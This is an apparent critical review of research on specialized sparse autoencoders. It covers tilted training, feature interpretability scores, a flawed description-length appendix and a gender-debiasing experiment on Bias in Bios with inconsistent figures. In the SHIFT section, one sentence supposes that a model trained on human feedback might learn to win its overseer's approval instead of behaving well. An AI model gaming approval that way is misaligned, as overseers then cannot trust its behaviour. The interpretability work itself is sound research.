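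Tilting did not improve patched perplexity. The tilted SSAEs matched the untilted ones at L0 values of about 85 to 100 on physics and 100 to 140 on toxicity, and did worse outside those ranges. The physics range is narrow, since the team compared retrieval methods from 60 to 140. At extreme L0 values, tilted training could raise the average loss or leave many features inactive. An adaptive penalty, which raises $\lambda$ when L0 is above a target and lowers it when L0 is below, controlled sparsity better and kept features from becoming inactive. Researchers would probably need a similar penalty to train tilted SSAEs outside these L0 ranges.

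### Are tilted features easier to explain?

Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether a written explanation of a feature could predict when it would be active. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the ten physics passages that activated a feature most and described what they had in common. Using that description, the same model then read ten other passages, five of which activated the feature, and marked the ones it expected to activate it. The F1 score measures how well its marks match the passages that actually did. Marking all ten would score 67 out of 100, so only scores well above that are informative.

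The tilted SSAEs scored best. The untilted SSAE had lower perplexity than the baseline but scored no better, so retrieval and finetuning alone did not make features easier to explain in this experiment. Dugan and colleagues did find such an improvement, but they used far more training text and a different task. Muhamed and colleagues think tilting helped because it produces coarser features, and coarse features are easier to describe. They cite earlier work in which wider SAEs had finer features and lower interpretability scores.

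If that is right, the result is awkward for a method meant to find rare concepts. Predicting which passages contain mathematical notation is much easier than predicting which ones concern a particular kind of disordered magnet, so an SAE could raise its average score just by having fewer features for specific topics like the magnet.

The printed explanations are consistent with this. Of the first ten or so features, seven were active in the untilted SSAE and four in the SSAE with a tilt of 500. Those four responded to the digit "0" in scientific text, mathematical notation, punctuation in technical writing, and commas. The general SAE had a feature with nearly the same description as each of the four. The untilted SSAE's feature for academic and scientific writing, which came closest to representing a subject in either list, was not active in the tilted SSAE. Four features are too few to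 characterize a dictionary of 16,384, but these four are generic, which makes them easy to explain.

A fairer test would compare features that are active equally often and use inactive passages that resemble the active ones. A feature for commas and a feature for spin glasses would then have similar chances of scoring well. Until someone runs this test, the higher F1 scores show that tilted features are more predictable, but give little evidence about whether they capture rarer concepts.

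### The description-length argument

An appendix to the paper offers a theoretical reason to expect more interpretable features from tilting. It relies on the minimum description length principle, which prefers the explanation that takes the fewest bits to write down. In the appendix's simplified setting, each of $k$ features is either on or off, and features switch on independently of one another. If a feature is on with probability $p$, recording its state takes on average

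$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

bits. The data form a large cluster of $N_A$ points and a small one of $N_B$ points. Tilting slightly raises the probability that a feature is on in the large cluster, which adds bits, and sharply lowers it in the small cluster, which saves them. The total falls if the saving per point in the small cluster, divided by the extra cost per point in the large one, exceeds $N_A/N_B$.

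The condition's arithmetic is sound, but the appendix assumes the sharp drop in the small cluster instead of deriving it from the tilted loss. Its reasoning is that an ordinary SAE activates many ill-suited features to compensate for fitting rare data poorly. But the SAE could just as well activate few features and accept the error, as happens in the simple calculation for a concept that no feature covers. Tilting would then activate more features in the small cluster and make the description longer.

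The numerical example also contains a mistake. It has 900 points in the large cluster, where the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.12, and 100 in the small one, where it falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The appendix gives $H(0.10) - H(0.12)$ as −0.031 bits, but that is the value for a rise to 0.11. The correct figure is −0.060. The total is then

$$900 \times (-0.0604) + 100 \times 0.5310 \approx -1.2$$

bits per feature, where the appendix has a saving of 25.2. The ratio is 8.8, just short of the 9 that the condition requires, so in the paper's own example tilting makes the description slightly longer. The version published at NAACL has the same error. Changing 0.12 to 0.11 would repair the example, which mainly shows how much the conclusion depends on probabilities that nobody measured.

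A larger problem is that the calculation counts only the bits for the features, not how well they reconstruct the activation. An SAE whose features are never on would get the best possible score, since $H(0) = 0$. *Interpretability as compression*, by Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, applies the same principle to SAEs but requires explanations to be accurate as well as concise. The tilted SAE on TinyStories had a higher average error, which a full calculation would count against it.

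### Cost and later work

Muhamed and colleagues warn that TERM takes more computation than ordinary training, since it needs an exponential for every example, and that high tilts can cause numerical instability and slow convergence. The exponentials should add little computation, because each token needs only one, compared with tens of millions of multiplications to encode and decode its activation. Instability is a risk if the formula is applied directly. At a tilt of 500, a loss of 0.18 is enough to push the exponential past the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold. The usual remedy is to subtract the batch's largest loss from every loss before taking exponentials, which leaves the weight on each example unchanged.

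Slow convergence is harder to avoid, because a gradient from one token is much noisier than one averaged over 4,096 tokens. Li and colleagues needed at most about twice as many iterations as ordinary training, but they tested no positive tilt above 200. A moderate tilt, chosen to suit the scale of the SAE's losses, would let more of the batch contribute to the gradient and might still help with rare concepts. The published SSAE results don't include such a setting.

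A later paper, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, argues theoretically that SAEs generally fail to recover a model's true features unless those features are extremely sparse. To address this, it also reweights the reconstruction loss, but toward parts of the activation that mostly reflect a single concept. The weights don't depend on which examples the SAE reconstructs worst, so the good results reported for this method aren't evidence for or against tilting.

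## Removing a gender signal from a profession classifier

Muhamed and colleagues also tested SSAEs on the practical task of stopping a classifier from using a person's gender to guess their profession. If a general SAE misses part of the gender signal, a researcher can't remove that part by switching off features, so an SAE that represents biographies better should help. All the SSAEs in this experiment were untilted.

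### The task and SHIFT

Bias in Bios is a dataset of short professional biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses it to build a training set of only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier can label every training biography correctly from gender alone. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of these four groups.

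The classifier is a linear probe, which makes its prediction from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Its input is the activation from the next-to-last layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, averaged over all the tokens in a biography. After training on the misleading set, its worst-group accuracy is 24.4%.

The usual remedy would be to add female professors and male nurses to the training data. Marks and colleagues wanted a method for cases where no such examples are available. One of their reasons comes from AI safety: a model trained on human feedback might learn to win its overseer's approval instead of behaving well, and the training data might not distinguish the two. Their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

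1. Find the SAE features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on the training set.
2. Inspect each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant features by setting their activations to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the probe on the same misleading training set.

In step 1, the effect of a feature with activation $a$ is the change in the classifier's loss when $a$ becomes zero:

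$$m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x).$$

Here $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct profession $y$ for biography $x$. Rerunning the model for every feature would be slow, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effect from the gradient, as $-a\,\partial m/\partial a$. A more accurate version averages the gradient over ten points between zero and $a$.

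A feature for "she" and a feature for hospitals both help the classifier on the training set, so the size of the effect can't show which one concerns gender. Step 2 therefore needs a human judge. Marks and colleagues found 67 features in step 1 and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the task.

Switching off a feature removes its contribution to the activation but leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. Any gender information in that error still reaches the classifier.

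### Results with SSAEs

Muhamed and colleagues used dense retrieval, seeded with five biographies, to collect 8 million tokens from the Pile. They then finetuned the general SAEs for every layer of Pythia-70M on this text for one epoch. Each layer has three SAEs of 32,768 features, one each for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. The general SAEs had already been trained on 2 billion tokens, so finetuning added only 0.4% more.

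| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT, general SAEs | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, SSAEs | 90.2 | 53.4 | 88.5 |
| SHIFT, general SAEs, probe retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| SHIFT, SSAEs, probe retrained | 93.4 | 51.9 | 89.5 |
| Oracle (trained on balanced data) | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender when "professor" counts as male and "nurse" as female, so 50% is ideal.

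The abstract's "12.5% increase" in worst-group accuracy is a rise of 12.5 percentage points, from 76.0% to 88.5%. Retraining the probe shrinks this difference to 0.5 points. Retraining needs only the labels the classifier already used, so there is little reason to skip it.

### A figure that doesn't add up

The 88.5 is also inconsistent with the other two numbers in its row. When the classifier labels a male professor or a female nurse correctly, its answer matches the person's gender too. When it labels a female professor or a male nurse correctly, its answer goes against their gender. Let $m$ be the average accuracy, in percent, on male professors and female nurses, and $n$ the average on female professors and male nurses. With four groups of equal size, profession accuracy $P$ and gender accuracy $G$ are

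$$P = \frac{m + n}{2}, \qquad G = \frac{m + (100 - n)}{2},$$

and therefore $n = P - G + 50$.

This gives an $n$ of 24.5 for the original classifier, very close to its worst-group accuracy, and 86.8 for SHIFT with SSAEs. The worst group can't score higher than the average of two groups, so a worst-group accuracy of 88.5 is impossible if all three accuracies come from the same predictions. If the profession and gender accuracies are right, worst-group accuracy rises by at most 10.8 points.

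The cause could be a typo, or the team could have measured the groups on a different run or a different sample of biographies. A quirk in shared evaluation code is also plausible, because a row in Marks and colleagues' own table has a similar problem. The average over female professors and male nurses doesn't include the inconsistent figure. SSAEs raise that average from 84.5 to 86.8, or from 91.1 to 91.5 with retraining, a much smaller improvement than the abstract suggests.

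### What the SSAEs were compared with

The rows for general SAEs match Marks and colleagues' published SHIFT results to the decimal, with and without retraining. For those results, people chose which features to switch off. Muhamed and colleagues describe a different procedure, in which they rank features by their effect on gender accuracy on the balanced set, try switching off between 1 and 200 of them, and keep the number that gives the best profession accuracy on a development set.

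Marks and colleagues had tested a simpler version of this, which switched off the 55 highest-ranked features. They called it a "feature skyline" because it uses balanced labels, which SHIFT is meant to do without. With general SAEs, its worst-group accuracy was 62.9, compared with 76.0 for human judgment. (This is the row with the similar problem: a worst group at 62.9 would put another group above 100%.)

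An automatic search is very unlikely to reproduce the results of human judgment to the decimal on all three measures. More likely, Muhamed and colleagues copied the general-SAE rows from the earlier paper and ran the automatic search only for the SSAEs. A baseline that switches off neurons also suggests this, because its results are identical in both papers even though Marks and colleagues switched off 55 neurons and Muhamed and colleagues describe a search from 1 to 200.

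If so, the comparison changes the SAEs, the way of choosing features and the labels available for choosing them at the same time. It isn't clear whether this favors the SSAEs or the general SAEs. The reported SSAE result would be 25.6 points better than the skyline's 62.9, but searching for the best number of features might have raised the general SAEs' score too. The version published at NAACL has the same rows and the same description of the search. Muhamed and colleagues add in its abstract that the gain is over the "pretrained general-purpose SAE".

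Unlike the physics experiment, this experiment also has no control finetuned on unselected text, so some or all of the improvement might have come from training on 8 million more tokens of any kind.

### Truncated dictionaries

Muhamed and colleagues also simulated a general SAE that lacks many relevant features. They kept only the first 4,096 features of each dictionary, an eighth of the total, and finetuned these smaller SAEs on the same retrieved text.

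| SAEs with 4,096 features | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 80.5 | 68.2 | 48.6 |
| Specialized | 89.6 | 52.2 | 78.8 |
| General, probe retrained | 80.0 | 68.8 | 57.1 |
| Specialized, probe retrained | 93.2 | 52.1 | 88.5 |

This is better evidence for finetuning. Marks and colleagues published no results for truncated SAEs, so Muhamed and colleagues must have run both sides of the comparison themselves, presumably with the same search. The effect is also large and remains after retraining. The general SAEs had so few features that much of the gender signal was probably in their reconstruction error, where SHIFT can't remove it. Finetuning probably moved that signal into features.

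But the features were missing because the dictionary had been truncated, not because they were rare. A feature's position in the dictionary is arbitrary, so the truncation would have removed common features along with rare ones. Finetuning on almost any English text might have restored features for "he" and "she", and the experiment had no control to show how much the retrieved biographies mattered.

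The truncated SSAEs also did about as well as the full-sized ones on female professors and male nurses (87.4 and 86.8 by the same calculation). Cutting the dictionary to an eighth of its size should have lowered the scores if success depended on many rare concepts.

### Gender is not a rare concept

Muhamed and colleagues attribute the SSAEs' advantage to additional features relevant to the subdomain. They found 908 active features in the SSAEs and 602 in the general SAEs, using a threshold of 0.01 to count a feature as active. They also mapped the features that most affected the classifier and labeled them by hand. The SSAE map was much larger, and its new features responded to gendered pronouns, gendered names, nursing and academia.

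The general SAEs already had features of all these kinds. The new features may divide the same concepts more finely, as happened with San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet, or the finetuned SAEs may be less sparse. More gender features could still make SHIFT work better by capturing more of the signal, but they aren't evidence that the SSAEs found concepts too rare for a general SAE. "He" and "she" are among the most common words in English. A feature for an uncommon first name would be a better example of a tail concept, but Muhamed and colleagues don't report results for names separately.

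A critique of SHIFT posted on a research forum in 2025 showed how much can be done on this task with common words. It began by noting that 10 of Marks and colleagues' 55 features came from the SAE just after the embedding, the step that turns each token into numbers before the first layer. At that point the model hasn't yet combined information from different tokens, so these features can respond only to individual words or word pieces.

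| Features switched off | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Only the 10 embedding features | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Only the other 45 | 84 | 58.5 |

The 10 embedding features account for most of the improvement in worst-group accuracy.

The critique then tried deleting pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr." from the biographies and training a new probe on layer 1, without any SAEs. Profession accuracy was 93.7% and worst-group accuracy 89.2%, compared with 93.4% and 89.5% for SSAEs with retraining. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, deleting words gave a profession accuracy of only 86.5%, well below the 93.1% for SHIFT with general SAEs and retraining. Word deletion matches SHIFT here only with a different layer, but it is far simpler than training an SAE for every part of the model.

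Samuel Marks, the first author of the SHIFT paper, agreed with the main criticism in a reply. He said the experiment could have tested two things. The first was whether SHIFT works as intended, since switching off features might have left enough gender information for the classifier to use. SHIFT passed that test. The second was whether SHIFT beats simpler methods, and the word-deletion result showed that it does not on this task.

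Marks was also unsure whether SHIFT would still work on harder problems where deleting words would fail. It might have succeeded on Bias in Bios only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it could fail on the same problems. He thought only further tests could settle the question, and saw very weak evidence so far that SHIFT would work more generally.

He did acknowledge that SHIFT can reveal a misleading signal nobody had noticed, whereas word deletion requires knowing what to delete. In a later comment he was less sure that interpretability helps discover such signals, and he put more weight on removing a known signal without labeled examples that isolate it. The same objection applies to SSAEs, perhaps more strongly, because their claimed strength is rare concepts and this task can be solved by deleting a short list of common words.

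### Later tests of SAEs on practical tasks

SAEBench, a public collection of tests for SAEs, includes an automated version of SHIFT. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, used it to test whether several SAEs work better together than one. For each pair of professions, they switched off the 20 features most associated with gender and calculated

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}},$$

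where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's profession accuracy, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is the accuracy with the features switched off, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 1 means that the method closed the whole gap.

On professors and nurses, again with Pythia-70M, a single SAE scored 0.039 and a wider one with eight times as many features scored 0.047. Eight SAEs trained in sequence, each on the error left by the ones before it, scored 0.066. This method extends the idea behind SAE Boost and had the best average score on all four pairs of professions tested with this model. However, its 95% confidence interval on professors and nurses overlaps with the wider SAE's, so its advantage over adding features to a single SAE is uncertain.

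All of these scores are tiny. On the same scale, the profession accuracies for SHIFT without retraining convert to 0.86 with general SAEs and 0.91 with SSAEs. Gadgil and colleagues switched off 20 features at a single layer, while Marks and colleagues switched off 55 across the whole model and used SAEs trained on far more text. Results on Bias in Bios evidently depend heavily on the setup, which is another reason to test both kinds of SAE under identical conditions. Gadgil and colleagues didn't test SSAEs, but they suggest combining SAEs trained on different subdomains as future work.

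Other practical tests have been discouraging. In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind found that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent better than classifiers using a few SAE features when both were tested on data unlike their training data. In an exchange that Marks reposted, one of the researchers also mentioned failed attempts at unlearning (removing knowledge or an ability from a model). The researcher thought most of the successes with SAEs were niche or contrived, apart from using them to discover things and suggest hypotheses.

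Marks disagreed about what the classifier test showed, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalize better than linear probes. He thought a fairer test would have a person use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may rely on, as in SHIFT. By that standard, the gender experiment was a sensible kind of test for SSAEs, despite the problems with its baseline and its choice of signal.

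Muhamed and colleagues name unlearning as a possible use for SSAEs. They see no reason to think their findings won't generalize, but say that more tasks and datasets are needed to confirm them, particularly in AI safety, healthcare and fairness, where rare concepts can matter most. A stronger version of the gender experiment would use an unwanted signal that a general SAE has been shown to miss and that no short word list can remove. It would also choose features the same way for the general SAE, an SAE finetuned on random text and the SSAE.
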